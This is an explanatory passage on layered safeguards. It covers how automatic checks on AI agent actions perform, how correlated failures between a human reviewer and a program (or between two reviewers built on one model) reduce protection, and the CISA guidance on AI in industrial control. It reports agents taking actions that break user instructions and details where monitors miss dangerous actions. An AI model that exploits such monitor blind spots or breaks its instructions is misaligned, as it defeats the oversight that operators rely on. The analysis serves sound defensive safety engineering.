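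Among the 160 actions it examined, the check missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary use. Anthropic has also changed the system since their test in April. Still, the difference shows that a miss rate measured on typical work can be a poor guide to unusual work, where a disaster may be more likely.

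A check can do better if it has information the user lacks. Hossain and colleagues built a program that records where the contents of each file came from. In their tests, it detected 89% of the steps that broke the user's instructions. When they let it block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused an unsafe result fell from 43% to 5%. The program compares an action with a restriction that somebody has written down, such as "summary totals only".

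Automatic checks mostly look for actions that the user did not authorize, which is their main weakness against routine dangers. CrowdStrike authorized its faulty update, and the vaccine plant at Pirbright was supposed to put its waste down the drain. A program that checked whether each action matched the instructions would have approved both. To stop them, it would have needed information about the missing input or the cracked pipes.

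### Several barriers with the same weakness

Since every safeguard sometimes fails, engineers often use several. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 100 times. If their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 10,000 times:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a shared cause that defeats both, such as a power failure or a wrong database entry. This shared cause occurs once in 1,000 times. Including the rare occasions when both fail for separate reasons, the chance that both fail is about one in 925, so the second barrier makes the system about nine times safer instead of 100 times.

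A third barrier with the same weakness adds almost no protection. Three fully independent barriers would fail together once in a million times, but with the shared cause, they still fail together about once in 1,000 times. A company with three barriers would often do better to remove a weakness they share than to add a fourth.

Anthropic's test provides rare data on how often a person and a program miss the same danger. Each judged the same 1,053 commands separately:

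| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the automatic check to human review cut the number of missed commands from 910 to 110, while adding human review to the automatic check cut it only from 116 to 110. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the failures had been independent, about 100 commands would have passed both checks, so this modest overlap removed more than half of the small benefit that human review could have added.

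Shared causes of failure are often easy to overlook because they lie outside the barriers. The backups at PocketOS were on the same volume as the data. Every market-wide US trading halt depends on one calculation of the S&P 500, so the MWCB Working Group recommended that a separate organization calculate the index too. Two AI reviewers built on the same language model may miss the same problems, even if they run on different computers and have different instructions.

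Barriers can also weaken one another. A person may check an action less carefully if they know a program has already checked it, and an engineer who trusts the final barrier may neglect the earlier ones. At Pirbright, the official who knew live virus was reaching the drains relied on the treatment plant at the end of the pipe.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint principles for using AI in *operational technology*, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. The principles advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a task needs AI, assign clear responsibility and test thoroughly. They also call for human oversight and ways to fail safely if the AI goes wrong.

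Like most official guidance on a new technology, this is mainly expert judgment. No trial has compared power companies that followed the principles with those that did not. But evidence from older systems and software agents supports some of the advice much better than the rest.

Fail-safe design has the strongest support, because hard limits and separate backups have reduced the damage in real accidents. A limit on how far an AI can open a valve should also work, as long as separate equipment enforces it. Engineers still have to choose carefully which state a system goes into when it fails, because stopping a pump may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. On a power grid, equipment that disconnects to protect itself can spread a blackout.

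There is good evidence that testing finds common faults, but passing tests doesn't prove that rare ones are absent. The advice to consider whether a task needs AI at all rests on the simple reasoning that an AI can't cause accidents in a task it doesn't perform. But leaving the task to people increases the risk if the AI would have done it more safely.

The most common form of human oversight in companies, a person approving a stream of requests, has the weakest evidence behind it. Oversight is more promising where requests are rare, the screen shows the likely effect, and the operator has time to investigate. On the afternoon of the 2011 blackout, someone approving each switching step would have needed to know the state of a neighboring utility's transformers, which even that utility's operator had missed.
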